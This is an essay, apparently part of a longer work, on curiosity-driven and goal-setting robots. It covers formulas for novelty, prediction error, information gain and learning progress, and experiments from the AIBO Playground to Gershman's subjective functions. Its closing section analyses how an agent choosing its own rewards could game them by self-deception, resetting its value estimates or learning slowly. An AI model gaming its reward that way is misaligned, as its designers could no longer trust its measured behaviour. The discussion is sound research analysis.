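| Generating goals from motivations (Luck and colleagues) | A log of goals that the robot's own motivations produced and no user supplied | Passes if its program picks its goals this way |
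| Making one's own law (Smithers) | The robot itself changes the rule for what counts as success | Fails, because its reward formula is fixed |
| Reflecting on one's preferences (Dworkin) | The robot represents a preference, judges it by another, and keeps or changes it as a result | Fails |
| Revising one's final goal (Totschnig) | The robot reinterprets or rejects what it ultimately pursues because of what it has learned about the world | Fails, unless a drifting classifier counts |
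| Having a bodily stake (Haselager, the enactive view, Heylighen) | The value grew out of activity that maintains the robot's own parts, and the robot would cease to exist if that activity failed | Fails, unless learned skills count as parts |
| Having the right history (Mele, Hakli and Mäkelä) | Training records show that nobody installed the value, and trials show that the robot can deliberately weaken it | Has the records but has never shown that it can weaken the value |

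## Rewarding a robot for learning about the world

The designers of the stacking arm gave it a reward for learning. To build such an arm, they would have to define that reward with a formula. One formula would lead the arm to play with the cups, while another might lead it to keep watching a flickering screen. Many of the formulas researchers have tried reward knowledge, meaning they depend on what the robot has already encountered, what it can predict or how its beliefs change.

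### Counting what is new

A designer can give the robot more reward in states it has rarely visited:

r = β / √N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the robot has been in state s, and β (beta) sets the size of the reward. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A robot with this reward spreads its visits across its surroundings, and the reward shrinks everywhere as the counts rise.

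Counting works well in a maze with a few hundred squares. But a camera almost never delivers the same image twice, so almost every step would put the arm in a new state and earn it the full reward. The designers therefore have to decide which images count as the same state. If they group images by which object the gripper is touching, the cups become familiar after a few touches, when the arm can still hardly stack them. If they record the position of every cup to the nearest millimetre, the arm could earn novelty rewards for months by nudging one cup around. So the designers influence what the arm will explore before it has done anything.

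Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the count with a pair of neural networks. One network, f, has random connection strengths that never change. It turns each image into a list of numbers, which mean nothing but are always the same for the same image. The other network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the images the robot has seen, and the reward is its error:

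r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. The learning network's error is small on images like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so it roughly indicates how many similar images the robot has seen. The error doesn't depend on whether the robot can predict what its actions will do. A robot arm that has seen thousands of images of falling cups will get little reward for dropping another, even if it can't predict where the cup will land.

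### Rewarding mistakes

To reward a robot for finding out what its actions do, a designer can give it a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The reward is then the prediction error:

r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

Here ŝ′ is the predicted state and s′ is the state that followed. Schmidhuber's first curious program, in 1990, used a reward proportional to such prediction errors. This reward leads the robot to situations that its model predicts poorly. As the robot gathers experience there, the model improves, the reward falls, and the robot moves on.

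That works as long as errors fall with experience, but some never do. If the arm faces a screen of random noise, it can't predict the next picture however long it watches, so every picture brings a large error and a large reward. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. A flickering lamp or leaves moving outside a window could have the same effect.

Pathak and colleagues tried to get around the problem in 2017 with their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which predicts selected features of an image rather than every pixel:

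r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The number η (eta) only sets the scale. The features φ (phi) come from a network that learns to infer the robot's action from the images before and after a step. Suppose the arm pushes a cup while leaves move outside the window. The cup's movement helps to identify the action and the leaves don't, so the features tend to leave them out, and the arm gets no reward for watching them. The module helps less if the arm can press a button that puts a new random picture on a screen. A change of picture is good evidence that the arm pressed the button, so the features may include the picture, which would make the noise rewarding again.

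Random network distillation copes with some kinds of noise. If a screen flips at random among twenty pictures, the reward fades once the robot has seen each picture often, even though the next one is still unpredictable. If the screen never repeats a picture, the reward can last much longer.

### Rewarding changes of belief

Information gain measures how far an observation has changed the robot's beliefs:

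r = Σ q(x) × log₂[q(x) / p(x)]

p(x) is the probability the robot gave to possibility x before the observation, q(x) is the probability it gives afterwards, and Σ means adding up over all the possibilities. Statisticians call this sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the arm considers it equally likely that a lid is loose or glued down, and then pulls it off, its belief that the lid was loose goes from 0.5 to 1. The gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5), which is 1 bit. Now suppose the arm tosses a coin that it knows to be fair. It can't predict the tosses, so its prediction error stays high, but no toss changes what it believes about the coin, and the information gain is 0.

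This may solve the problem of the noisy screen, depending on which beliefs the formula covers. The robot's beliefs about how the world works stop changing once it has worked out that the screen is random. But a robot rewarded for changes in its beliefs about what is in front of the camera could still get stuck, because those change with every new picture.

Researchers can't compute information gain exactly for large networks, so they approximate it. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier approaches. VIME estimates how much the robot has learned about the effects of its actions. Other methods train several world models and reward the robot for going where their predictions differ. On a noisy screen, the models should all end up predicting the same average grey, so their predictions stop differing even though they are still wrong.

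### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's solution was to reward improvement instead of error. The program in Schmidhuber (1991), *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, learned to maximise the expected rate of change in the reliability of its predictions. A simple version of learning progress is

LP = average error some time ago − average error recently

Suppose the arm can already predict how the ball rolls, has just started pushing a cup, and can also turn its camera to a screen of random noise. It has tried each of them four times, with these errors:

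| | Try 1 | Try 2 | Try 3 | Try 4 | Latest prediction error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 |
| Cup | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 |
| Noisy screen | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |

An arm rewarded for prediction error chooses the screen, where its error is 0.90, over the cup, where its error is 0.40. This gap grows as the arm learns about the cup. An arm rewarded for learning progress chooses the cup, because that is the only object it is getting better at predicting. An arm rewarded based on visit counts would have no preference, because after four visits to each, all three objects would earn 1/√4 = 0.5.

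Measured learning progress can also be due to luck. If the screen's errors had come in the order 1.00, 1.00, 0.90, 0.90, the arm would have recorded progress of 0.10. Averaging over more tries makes this rarer, but the arm then takes longer to detect real progress. A more serious difficulty is deciding which errors to compare. If the arm watches the screen and then turns to the ball, its error drops from 0.90 to 0.05. This drop of 0.85 is almost three times its progress with the cup, even though the arm has learned nothing. Kaplan and Oudeyer point out in *Intrinsically motivated machines* that a robot could go back and forth between hard and easy situations in this way. They solve this by comparing errors only within the same kind of situation, so the robot also has to learn to sort situations into kinds.

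People seem to be sensitive to something like learning progress. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, review experiments in which people were least curious about a question when they had no idea of the answer or felt sure of it. When people could choose freely among tasks, the models that best fitted their choices included learning progress. These findings support learning progress as an account of human curiosity, but they don't show whether a robot can measure it reliably.

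### The Playground Experiment

The best-known test of learning progress on a physical robot used an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) ran an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity on it, which they presented in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*. The test is called the Playground Experiment, after an earlier paper, *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues.

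In the experiment Kaplan and Oudeyer describe, the robot lay on a play mat and could turn its head, move its arm, bite and make sounds. The toys around it included an elephant ear that it could bite and a hanging toy that it could hit. The researchers had also programmed a second robot, the "adult", to imitate the first robot's sounds under certain conditions. The learning robot started with no information about which actions caused which effects. Each session lasted about half a day.

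The algorithm has two parts. A predictor uses the robot's situation and a possible action to predict what the sensors will register next. A metapredictor sorts situations into kinds, tracks the predictor's errors for each kind, and uses how quickly those errors are falling to estimate how much the robot would learn from a given action. The robot tends to choose the action with the highest estimate, and then updates both parts with what happened.

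Suppose such a robot faces four activities: one it has already mastered, one it can't learn, one it can learn fast and one it can learn slowly. It should start with the fast one, switch to the slow one when its progress levels off, and mostly avoid the other two. Kaplan and Oudeyer use this idealised case to explain how an order of activities can arise without anyone setting it in advance.

On the play mat, a typical run went through these stages:

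1. The robot moved at random and mostly didn't look at the objects or touch them.
2. It concentrated on one kind of action at a time, without aiming at anything suitable. It tried to bite in all directions, then just looked around, then barked in all directions, went back to biting, and finally hit out in all directions.
3. It began to match actions to objects, biting the elephant ear or hitting the hanging toy.
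4. It concentrated on making sounds towards the adult robot and listening to the imitations.

Nobody had programmed the learning robot to take an interest in the adult robot. The same rule that led it to bite the ear later led it to "talk". In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) used this kind of experiment to argue that children may discover communication through exploration and play. A robot with no social motive ended up in a vocal exchange, so this route is possible, but the experiment doesn't show that children take it.

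The researchers also gave the robot more help than the word "discover" suggests. As *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* points out, the AIBO selected from ready-made behaviours and didn't have to learn to control its joints. About 30% of its choices were random. It considered only the reward from its next step (equivalent to a discount γ of 0), so it could not have chosen a dull activity in order to reach a more interesting one.

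Kaplan and Oudeyer's four stages come from one typical run, and other runs need not follow the same order. Three in ten of a robot's choices are random, so one robot might hit the hanging toy in its first few minutes while another misses it for hours, and their estimates of progress would then differ. The effect on later stages is harder to predict, but different robots might well converge on a similar sequence, because the toys and behaviours are the same in every run and some skills depend on others. Even if two robots developed different favourites, these might not last long enough to count as values, since the interests in the typical run replaced one another within half a day.

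The same paper on humanoids reports an experiment that is even closer to the imaginary stacking arm. Ngo and colleagues gave a Katana robot arm a curiosity reward, and it learned to build a tower although its reward included nothing specific to stacking. The arm had built-in movements for picking things up and putting them down, and its designers had chosen which features it would extract from overhead camera images. The rest of the design therefore made a preference for stacking easy to acquire, since an arm that can do little except pick things up and put them down is quite likely to end up with a tower.

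### Simulated arms that disturb the furniture

Robots can now learn a world model directly from camera images, with far fewer ready-made parts than the AIBO had. In 2026, Zarifis and colleagues tested a system that does this, called DySCOVER, on robot arms with no task in a physics simulator. One network learned to compress each camera image and reconstruct it, and another learned to predict the next compressed image from the arm's action. The arm earned reward for images the first network reconstructed badly and for movements whose results the second network predicted badly.

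Plain prediction error had an unwelcome effect. Large movements change the picture more than small ones, so they tend to produce larger errors, and the arm learned to make big, jerky movements. In a sense it had become its own noisy screen. Zarifis and colleagues therefore trained another small network to predict how large the error, e, would normally be for a given action in a given state. With b as that expected error, and leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithms stable, the corrected reward is

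r = max(0, log e − log b)

If a wild swing gives an error of 0.8 and the expected error is also 0.8, the reward is 0. If pushing a cup gives an error of 0.3 when the expected error is 0.1, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. Like the swing, a noisy screen would earn little reward because its expected error is high. The formula rewards errors that are larger than expected, whereas learning progress rewards errors that are getting smaller, but both reduce the reward for errors that stay high.

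After 10 million steps, Zarifis and colleagues tested how well each arm's network reconstructed 3,000 new images. Compared with a reward for badly reconstructed images alone, the corrected reward cut the error by 14.5%, adding the uncorrected prediction error cut it by 6.8%, and using prediction error alone cut it by 3.7%. Results varied by about 2% to 4% between runs with different random starting points, so the 3.7% gain may be chance, but the 14.5% gain probably isn't.

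The researchers then put objects in the scene. The DySCOVER arm moved objects more than 5 centimetres 18% more often than an arm rewarded only for badly reconstructed images, and its largest displacements averaged 17.9 centimetres, compared with 12.2 for the other arm. Neither arm was explicitly rewarded for moving objects. This is a good small example of an interest that nobody specified, but the result is an average over training, and the researchers didn't test whether the interest would last. They also measured success by the quality of the reconstructed images, so it is unclear whether the arms learned anything useful for handling objects.

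### Children, adults and agents in the same world

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared artificial curiosity with human curiosity in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft. Players can gather food, collect wood and stone, make tools and fight monsters. The study tested 26 children aged 8 to 12, 24 adults and several kinds of learning program. The people played for up to 20 minutes, with no score and no instructions about what to aim for. Each program trained for a million steps.

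One type of program, NovelD, used random network distillation to reward crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. Another, APT, earned reward for spreading its visits over as many different states as possible, measured as entropy. The adults explored more than both programs on every measure. NovelD did about as well as the children, except that it covered less of the map.

APT did worse than the other trained programs even on entropy, the quantity its reward was meant to increase. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this happened because they calculated entropy over simplified states, such as what the player was facing and carrying, while APT's reward depended on the program's more detailed input. A program can keep finding variety in that input without doing anything that matters in the game, a problem the researchers compare to the noisy television.

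They also measured information gain. If a player has tried an action in a given state N times, the accumulated information is log(1 + N), so the first try adds log 2, or about 0.69, and the tenth adds only about 0.10. Adults with higher information gain also achieved more in the game, but the researchers found no such correlation in children. One possible reason is that a player can collect a lot of information by trying things that have no effect, such as an action that does nothing to a tree and so produces no wood. Empowerment, which measures how much a player's actions can influence what happens next, correlated with achievement in both groups.

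Lidayan and colleagues conclude that people have more effective forms of intrinsic motivation than these programs. That may be right, but the adults could also use a lifetime of knowledge to guess, for example, that an axe cuts wood, while the programs started from nothing. The correlations don't show what motivated the players either, since someone who plays well for any reason will tend to reach more states. Having goals may also matter, not only being rewarded for knowledge. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who more often mentioned goals, such as getting some stones, achieved more (r = 0.80). This is only a hint, because there were so few children and the more successful ones may simply have had more goals to talk about.

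### Curiosity alongside a task

Designers can also combine curiosity with an ordinary task. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) trained a simulated robot with two wheels and an arm to follow commands such as "push left the red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120. Whenever the robot completed one of the possible actions, a tutor's voice named it, even if nobody had asked for that action.

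The robot's total reward had three parts:

r = information gain + reward for completing the command + randomness of movement

Information gain here is how much new sensations change the robot's beliefs about its current situation. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, compared with 41% for robots without the curiosity term. The robots without curiosity nearly caught up after 120,000 rounds, reaching 80.8%, so curiosity made learning roughly twice as fast.

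Halfway through training, the curious robots often ignored the command and knocked objects over. "We didn't tell the robot to play around like a child," Tinker says in OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*. Curiosity is a plausible cause, though the reward for random movement may have contributed. In a preprint of the same paper, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) report that the fully trained robots went for their goals quickly and accurately. Knocking things over seems to have been a phase, like the AIBO's barking, and perhaps it ended because the robots had little left to learn from it.

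### What the designer decides

When a designer rewards a robot for learning about the world, the designer sets the rule for what counts as interesting, but the robot's surroundings and learning history determine what meets that rule. Kaplan and Oudeyer call a situation where the robot is learning fastest a "progress niche". They stress that niches depend on the robot's body, its way of learning and what it has learned so far, as well as on its surroundings. The cups are a niche for the arm in its third week, but they weren't in its first hour, when it couldn't yet control its gripper, and they wouldn't be for an arm with no gripper. A niche disappears as the robot learns to predict what happens there.

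A designer can't predict the robot's future interests from the reward formula, but can still influence them. Better cameras let the robot detect more differences, which gives it more to learn. Ready-made movements make some activities possible early. The rule for sorting situations into kinds determines where the robot can detect progress, and removing the bell from the table rules out an interest in bells. Someone who wanted a robot to take up stacking could make these choices to encourage it without mentioning towers in the reward. So if a preference doesn't appear in the reward formula, that is weak evidence that the designers didn't intend it.

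## Rewarding skill and letting the robot set its own goals

A robot can predict the results of its actions perfectly and still be unable to complete a task. The stacking arm may predict exactly how a cup will fall if released too early, and so get no further reward for prediction, while its towers keep collapsing. A reward for competence would still encourage it to practise. But such a reward needs goals, and without a user to set them, the robot's own program has to supply them.

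*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate goals, pursue them and score their own attempts. Nobody tells such robots what to aim for, which makes them look like good candidates for having their own values, but people write the programs that set the goals. Some of these programs restrict the choice of goals much more than others.

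### The goal-setting loop

In Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (2016), Baldassarre and his colleague Vieri Santucci stress that an agent can call up a goal even when the thing it represents is not in front of it. Colas and colleagues turn this idea into something an engineer can program, by defining a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures how fully the robot has achieved it. For the arm, z might be a list of target positions for three cups. R might return 1 if every cup ends up within a centimetre of its target, and 0 otherwise.

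The arm then goes through a loop:

1. It observes where everything on the table is.
2. It picks a goal from the space of possible goals, such as a three-cup tower near the left edge.
3. It attempts the goal, using a policy that takes the goal as an input alongside the current state. One network can therefore learn to pursue many goals.
4. It scores the attempt with R.
5. It updates its policy, using this attempt and earlier ones.
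6. It updates its estimate of how good it is at goals of this kind, and uses the new estimates to choose again.

In the fifth step, the robot can also learn from failed attempts. If a cup rolls off the tower and stops 20 centimetres to the right, the arm has failed to build a tower, but the attempt still shows how to move a cup to that spot. The robot can treat that spot as the original goal and learn from the attempt as a success. Engineers call this hindsight learning, and it greatly reduces the number of attempts a robot needs.

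In this literature, an agent counts as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers decide how to describe goals, which descriptions are valid, and how to score attempts. Engineers make all three decisions in most of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey. For example, they might describe a goal by the coordinates of each block, allow only positions that the gripper can reach, and score an attempt by the distance between the blocks and their targets.

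The engineers' choice of goal space limits which goals the arm can have. If z contains only cup positions, the arm can never have the goal of ringing the bell, even if it knocks the bell over every day. It could become very skilled with cups, and an observer might conclude that it preferred them, even though it could not represent goals involving anything else.

Some systems learn the goal space from experience, the subject of *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018). A common method trains a network to generate images resembling those the robot has seen, then uses the generated images as goals. This removes the hand-written list of coordinates. But Colas and colleagues point out that the robot's goals then stay within the range of what it has already encountered, which limits what it can discover. They describe one program, IMAGINE, that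 can go beyond this range by recombining words from descriptions of things it has done to describe something it has never done.

### Choosing by competence progress

Once the robot has a space of goals, it needs a rule for choosing among them. Competence progress applies the idea of learning progress to skill instead of prediction:

CP(g) = |recent success rate at g − earlier success rate at g|

The vertical bars mean that a fall in success counts as much as a rise. Suppose the arm has attempted three goals twenty times each:

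| Goal | Success in attempts 1–10 | Success in attempts 11–20 | CP | (1 − recent success) × CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the bell | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stack two cups | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Build a three-cup tower | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

An arm that follows competence progress practises the two-cup stack. The last column uses a variant that Colas and colleagues also report, which multiplies progress by the failure rate so that the robot favours goals it is still bad at. Under that rule the arm chooses the tower. The two arms would have had the same experience and would differ only in the failure-rate factor, which an engineer added to the formula.

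Other designers have the robot choose goals of intermediate difficulty. This is simpler, because the robot needs only its current success rate, not a history. But it fails on goals that depend on luck. If the arm's goal is to make a coin land heads up, it will succeed about half the time however much it practises, and the rule will treat coin-tossing as ideal practice. The arm's competence progress at coin-tossing, by contrast, would average out near 0.

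The absolute value in the formula suggests another explanation for why the arm keeps returning to its cups after several weeks. If the gripper's rubber wears down and success at the two-cup stack falls from 1.0 to 0.7, CP rises from 0 to 0.3 and the arm goes back to a goal it had dropped. To an observer, this could look like fondness for the task.

### Early comparisons on robots

In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, Merrick (2010) tested whether it matters which intrinsic reward a robot has. By a "value system" she means the part of the program that computes the reward, not a set of lasting preferences. Her robot was a Lego "crab" with one motor for its left legs, another for its right legs, and a sensor for tilt and acceleration. She ran it five times with each of four rewards, and each run lasted 4,000 steps, or about half an hour.

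The novelty reward favoured sensor readings that the robot had never encountered or had not encountered for a long time. The interest reward was highest for moderate novelty. The competence reward kept a behaviour attractive until the robot's learning error on it became small, so "competence" meant that the robot could accurately predict its own reward. The fourth reward was a random number, included for comparison.

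Merrick measured how much of its time the robot spent repeating cycles of postures. All three motivated versions did so significantly more than the random one, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The versions motivated by novelty or interest repeated a behaviour for short periods and came back to it up to three times, while the version motivated by competence stayed with a behaviour for longer but tended not to return to it.

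A robot that keeps returning to something looks more like it has a lasting preference than one that finishes and moves on. On this evidence, then, a competence reward alone seems a poor way to produce values, though half an hour is a short time to judge from. Merrick also found that repetition alone can mislead. When she removed the penalty for very low novelty from the interest reward, the robot scored very high on stability because it kept its starting posture for the whole run.

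None of the rewards led the crab to walk, and it mostly learned to raise and lower its legs. In an earlier experiment, a simpler robot with a single motor for all its legs had learned to walk using a variant of the competence reward that also penalised staying still. What a robot learned to do therefore depended at least as much on its body as on its reward.

Merrick's robot did not represent its goals separately, whereas other early robots chose goals explicitly. In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013), a robot arm chose which positions to try to reach. After its first 83 goals, it could reach only positions near the limit of its range, because simple joint movements tend to end there. It then learned to reach other positions within its range.

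Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017) built a harder test in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*. A humanoid robot sat in front of two joysticks. The right one controlled a smaller toy robot, which could push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball lit up a ring of lights when it moved fast and made a sound when it touched the edge of the arena. To turn on the lights, the robot had to discover this chain of tools without being told about it.

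The engineers defined fifteen goal spaces, one for each object the robot could track. A goal was a path for that object to follow over five seconds, such as a particular sweep of the left joystick. Eight of the fifteen objects were distractors that the robot could not affect, including two that moved at random. The engineers did not tell the robot which objects were distractors.

Forestier and colleagues compared five ways of exploring, each for 5,000 movements, which took about ten hours. They ran the version with purely random movements once and each of the others three times:

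- With random movements, the robot explored well with its hand but hardly affected anything else.
- With goals only for the ball, it did no better than with random movements, because it kept aiming at the ball before it could work the joysticks.
- With a hand-written sequence of objects, it did well in some runs and badly in others, depending on whether it discovered the next object in time.
- With an object chosen at random for each goal, it did much better and discovered the lights and the sound.
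- With objects chosen by competence progress, it did about as well as with objects chosen at random.

Having many goals helped because attempts at one goal sometimes led to progress on another. Random movements almost never reached the right joystick, but about 5% of the robot's attempts to move the left joystick did. About 15% of its attempts to move the right joystick then moved the toy robot, compared with less than 5% of attempts aimed at the hand or the left joystick.

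The last two results weaken the case that the robot's "interests" explain what it learned. When the robot chose objects at random, it couldn't affect more than half of the ones it chose, yet it explored about as well as the robot that followed its own progress. Three runs per version are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the measure was how many different outcomes the robot produced, not how accurately it could hit a target. Competence progress did lead the robot from easier objects to harder ones, but the robot didn't need that order to discover the lights.

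### A millirobot with five skills

Goal-setting no longer needs much computing power. Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch (2026), in *tinyDSM*, fitted it into 9 kilobytes of memory on a wheeled robot that weighs 150 grams. A separate computer with a camera tells the robot where it is, and the robot does the rest on a cheap microcontroller. At each step it works on the available skill with the highest motivation:

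motivation = novelty × progress × difficulty

Novelty starts at 50 for each skill, drops by 10% every time the robot practises it and slowly rises towards a limit of 100 while the robot does something else. Progress depends on fitness f, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the robot performs the skill. Progress rises from 20 when f is 0 to 100 as f approaches 0.95, then drops sharply, because at 0.95 the skill counts as learned. It therefore measures how well the robot has learned a skill rather than how fast it is improving. Difficulty is log₂(2 + the summed fitness of the skill's prerequisites), so a skill that builds on others the robot has mastered gets a bonus.

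Suppose the robot has practised driving straight ten times in a row and reached a fitness of 0.5. Novelty is 50 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 17.4, progress is about 62.1 and difficulty is 1, so motivation is about 1,083. The robot has also just mastered turning on the spot, which makes turning by a set angle available as a new skill. For that skill, novelty is 50, progress is 20 and difficulty is log₂(2.95), or about 1.56, so motivation is about 1,561 and the robot switches to it.

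The physical robot went from basic movements to driving in a square within 15 minutes. About six and a half minutes into another run, Kobelrausch and colleagues loaded it with 380 grams, more than twice its own weight. The load made its learned distances and angles wrong, so fitness fell and motivation for those skills jumped. The robot relearned them over about nine minutes without being told that anything had changed.

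After the robot had learned to drive in a square, it drove in squares for most of the rest of the experiment, with occasional returns to simpler movements. The square was a fixed sequence of commands with no learning routine of its own, so practice could not improve it directly. The robot's preference was persistent and unprompted, but it can be traced largely to the difficulty factor in the formula, which favours skills with many prerequisites. Kobelrausch and colleagues say they intended this.

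The preference is also sensitive to the formula's constants. Kobelrausch and colleagues compared six settings in simulation. The robot had typically gone about 24 steps without choosing its most neglected skill under the best setting, and about 186 under the worst. The engineers wrote all five skills and their prerequisites into a graph that stays fixed while the robot runs, so the robot decides only when to practise each skill.

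### Goals that a language model proposes

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed list with a pretrained model that proposes tasks in ordinary language. Their system, called RATs, also writes code to carry out each task, checks the result, diagnoses failures and saves successful pieces of code as reusable skills. The robot plays in simulation before anyone gives it a task.

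The model suggests several tasks, and a formula picks among them:

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r)

Novelty is high for combinations of object and skill that the robot has rarely tried. The number r is a cautious estimate of how often the skills that the task needs have succeeded, and 4r(1 − r) is highest when r is 0.5. In the fifteenth round of one run, the model proposed five tasks in a room with a cabinet. The system rejected picking up a cloth because the simulator did not support it. The other four all had a novelty of 1:

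| Proposed task | r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The robot had lifted objects in 5 of 12 attempts. The formula uses a lower figure, 0.19, so that a few lucky successes don't make a skill look reliable. The robot had no matching skill for the cloth, so the system used its designers' default of 0.05. The robot chose the tissue box, though a different default could have led it to choose the cloth. It failed four times and then drafted new code for centring its grip.

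Play made the robot better at tasks that people set later. On simulated table-top tasks, a simple code-writing agent succeeded 23.2% of the time without any play. Skills from 50 rounds of randomly chosen play raised this to 24.7%, while skills from 50 rounds that used the formula raised it to 32.3%. So the choice of goals mattered here, unlike in the joystick experiment. Giving the simple agent more retries instead of play, with a similar amount of computing, raised its success rate only to 26.0%. The full system reached 43.8%, but most of that gain came from its better planning and checking, since it scored 36.3% without play.

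The evidence from physical robots is more limited. Skills learned through play raised success on two cube-handling tasks from 24 of 80 trials to 31 of 80, which could be chance. On two other tasks, swapping cubes and closing a drawer, they raised it from 2 of 60 to 15 of 60, which is much less likely to be chance.

Zhang and colleagues had instructed the model to be exploratory, so the curious wording of proposals such as "I wonder if I can pull the walkie-talkie closer to me" is not evidence that the system developed an interest of its own. The proposals also don't show what such models do when nobody gives them a task.

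### Rewards defined by the agent's own state

In all of these systems, an engineer has written the rule for choosing goals to suit a particular kind of robot. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a more general approach, in which an agent gets its objectives from a "subjective function" that depends on its own internal state. An objective function, the quantity that a learner tries to increase, normally makes no reference to the learner. For example, a reward of 1 for each stacked cup would be the same for any robot at the table. With a subjective function, two robots in identical surroundings could have different goals because they know or expect different things.

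His agent makes decisions at two levels. At the lower level, it has a goal g, such as a three-cup tower, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. It learns a policy and a value function for that goal in the usual way. At the upper level, its action is to choose the goal, which determines what earns a reward at the lower level. It tries to choose goals that increase the subjective function.

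If the subjective function were simply expected reward, the agent would pick the nearest easy goal again and again. Gershman's proposal is that it should pick goals where it expects to do better than its own forecast. The forecast error at each step is the bracketed part of the rule that the arm uses to update its value estimates:

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

V̂ is the agent's estimate of future reward, and δ (delta) is positive when things go better than expected. The expected prediction error, U, is the discounted sum of these errors over the whole attempt. When the agent adds them up, nearly everything cancels. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁), and the second, after discounting, contains −γV̂(s₁), and so on down the line. If the estimates stay fixed during the attempt, only the rewards and the starting estimate remain:

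U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

V is the true value, meaning the discounted reward that the agent would actually get on average with its present policy. A goal is attractive, then, to the extent that the agent underrates its own prospects. Suppose the arm is considering four goals:

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | U = V − V̂ | V − 0.2V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the bell | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Build a three-cup tower | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
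| Build a ten-cup tower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Balance a cup on the ball | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |

The arm chooses three-cup towers because it has become better at them than its estimate reflects. It ignores the bell, which it has mastered, and the ten-cup tower, which it cannot build, and it avoids the goal at which it overestimates its ability. Once its estimate for the three-cup tower has risen to 0.6, it stops favoring that goal too.

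Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, which equals V − (1 − α)V̂. The last column of the table uses α = 0.8, and the bell scores highest there. An agent with a high α keeps going back to reliable rewards after it has learned all about them. The mixture would therefore allow lasting preferences, which the pure version rules out, but somebody has to choose α.

Gershman sets out five criteria for a good subjective function:

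1. The agent should come to cover a wide range of goals and not circle among a few. Expected prediction error achieves this because a mastered goal drops to 0.
2. Coverage should grow efficiently, with the agent taking on achievable goals and moving on promptly. Goals that are too easy or too hard give an error of 0 or less.
3. The function should need little extra machinery. Learners of this kind already compute prediction errors.
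4. The agent should find it hard to cheat by deceiving itself.
5. The function should not depend on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the agent's state. Gershman says that his proposal meets this criterion but argues for it less than for the other four.

Self-deception is a serious worry for any agent that can choose its own rewards, since it could assign a high reward to every state and stop doing anything. Under Gershman's proposal, the agent would gain nothing by this. If every step brought a reward of 1 and γ were 0.9, the true value would be 10 everywhere. The agent would soon expect 10, and U would be 0. An agent could also try to stay pleasantly surprised by learning too slowly for its estimates to catch up. Gershman replies that slow learning would reduce the value it obtains.

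That reply works if the agent's skill depends on its estimates, but many robots store the policy separately from the value function. If such a robot could reset its estimate for the three-cup tower to 0 without losing its stacking skill, every tower would count as a new surprise worth 0.6. A robot can't do this if none of its actions alter its own estimates, so the protection seems to come partly from the robot's design and not only from the formula.

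It is also hard to see how the agent would calculate U. It doesn't know V, and if it did, it would correct its estimate and the difference would vanish. Gershman recognises that the upper level has to anticipate which goals will bring good surprises, and says that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. Starting every estimate at 0 might be a workable approximation, since any achievable goal would turn out better than expected. But the robot's early interests would then depend on pessimistic estimates that its designers chose.

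Gershman prefers his measure to competence progress partly because it accounts for the direction of change. Measures that ignore direction can attract an agent to goals that are turning out worse than it expected, which is a drawback if those goals are unpleasant but an advantage if the robot has been damaged. The millirobot, for example, returned to its skills because its performance had dropped. A robot that followed expected prediction error would overrate those skills just after the weight was added, and might avoid them when it most needed practice.

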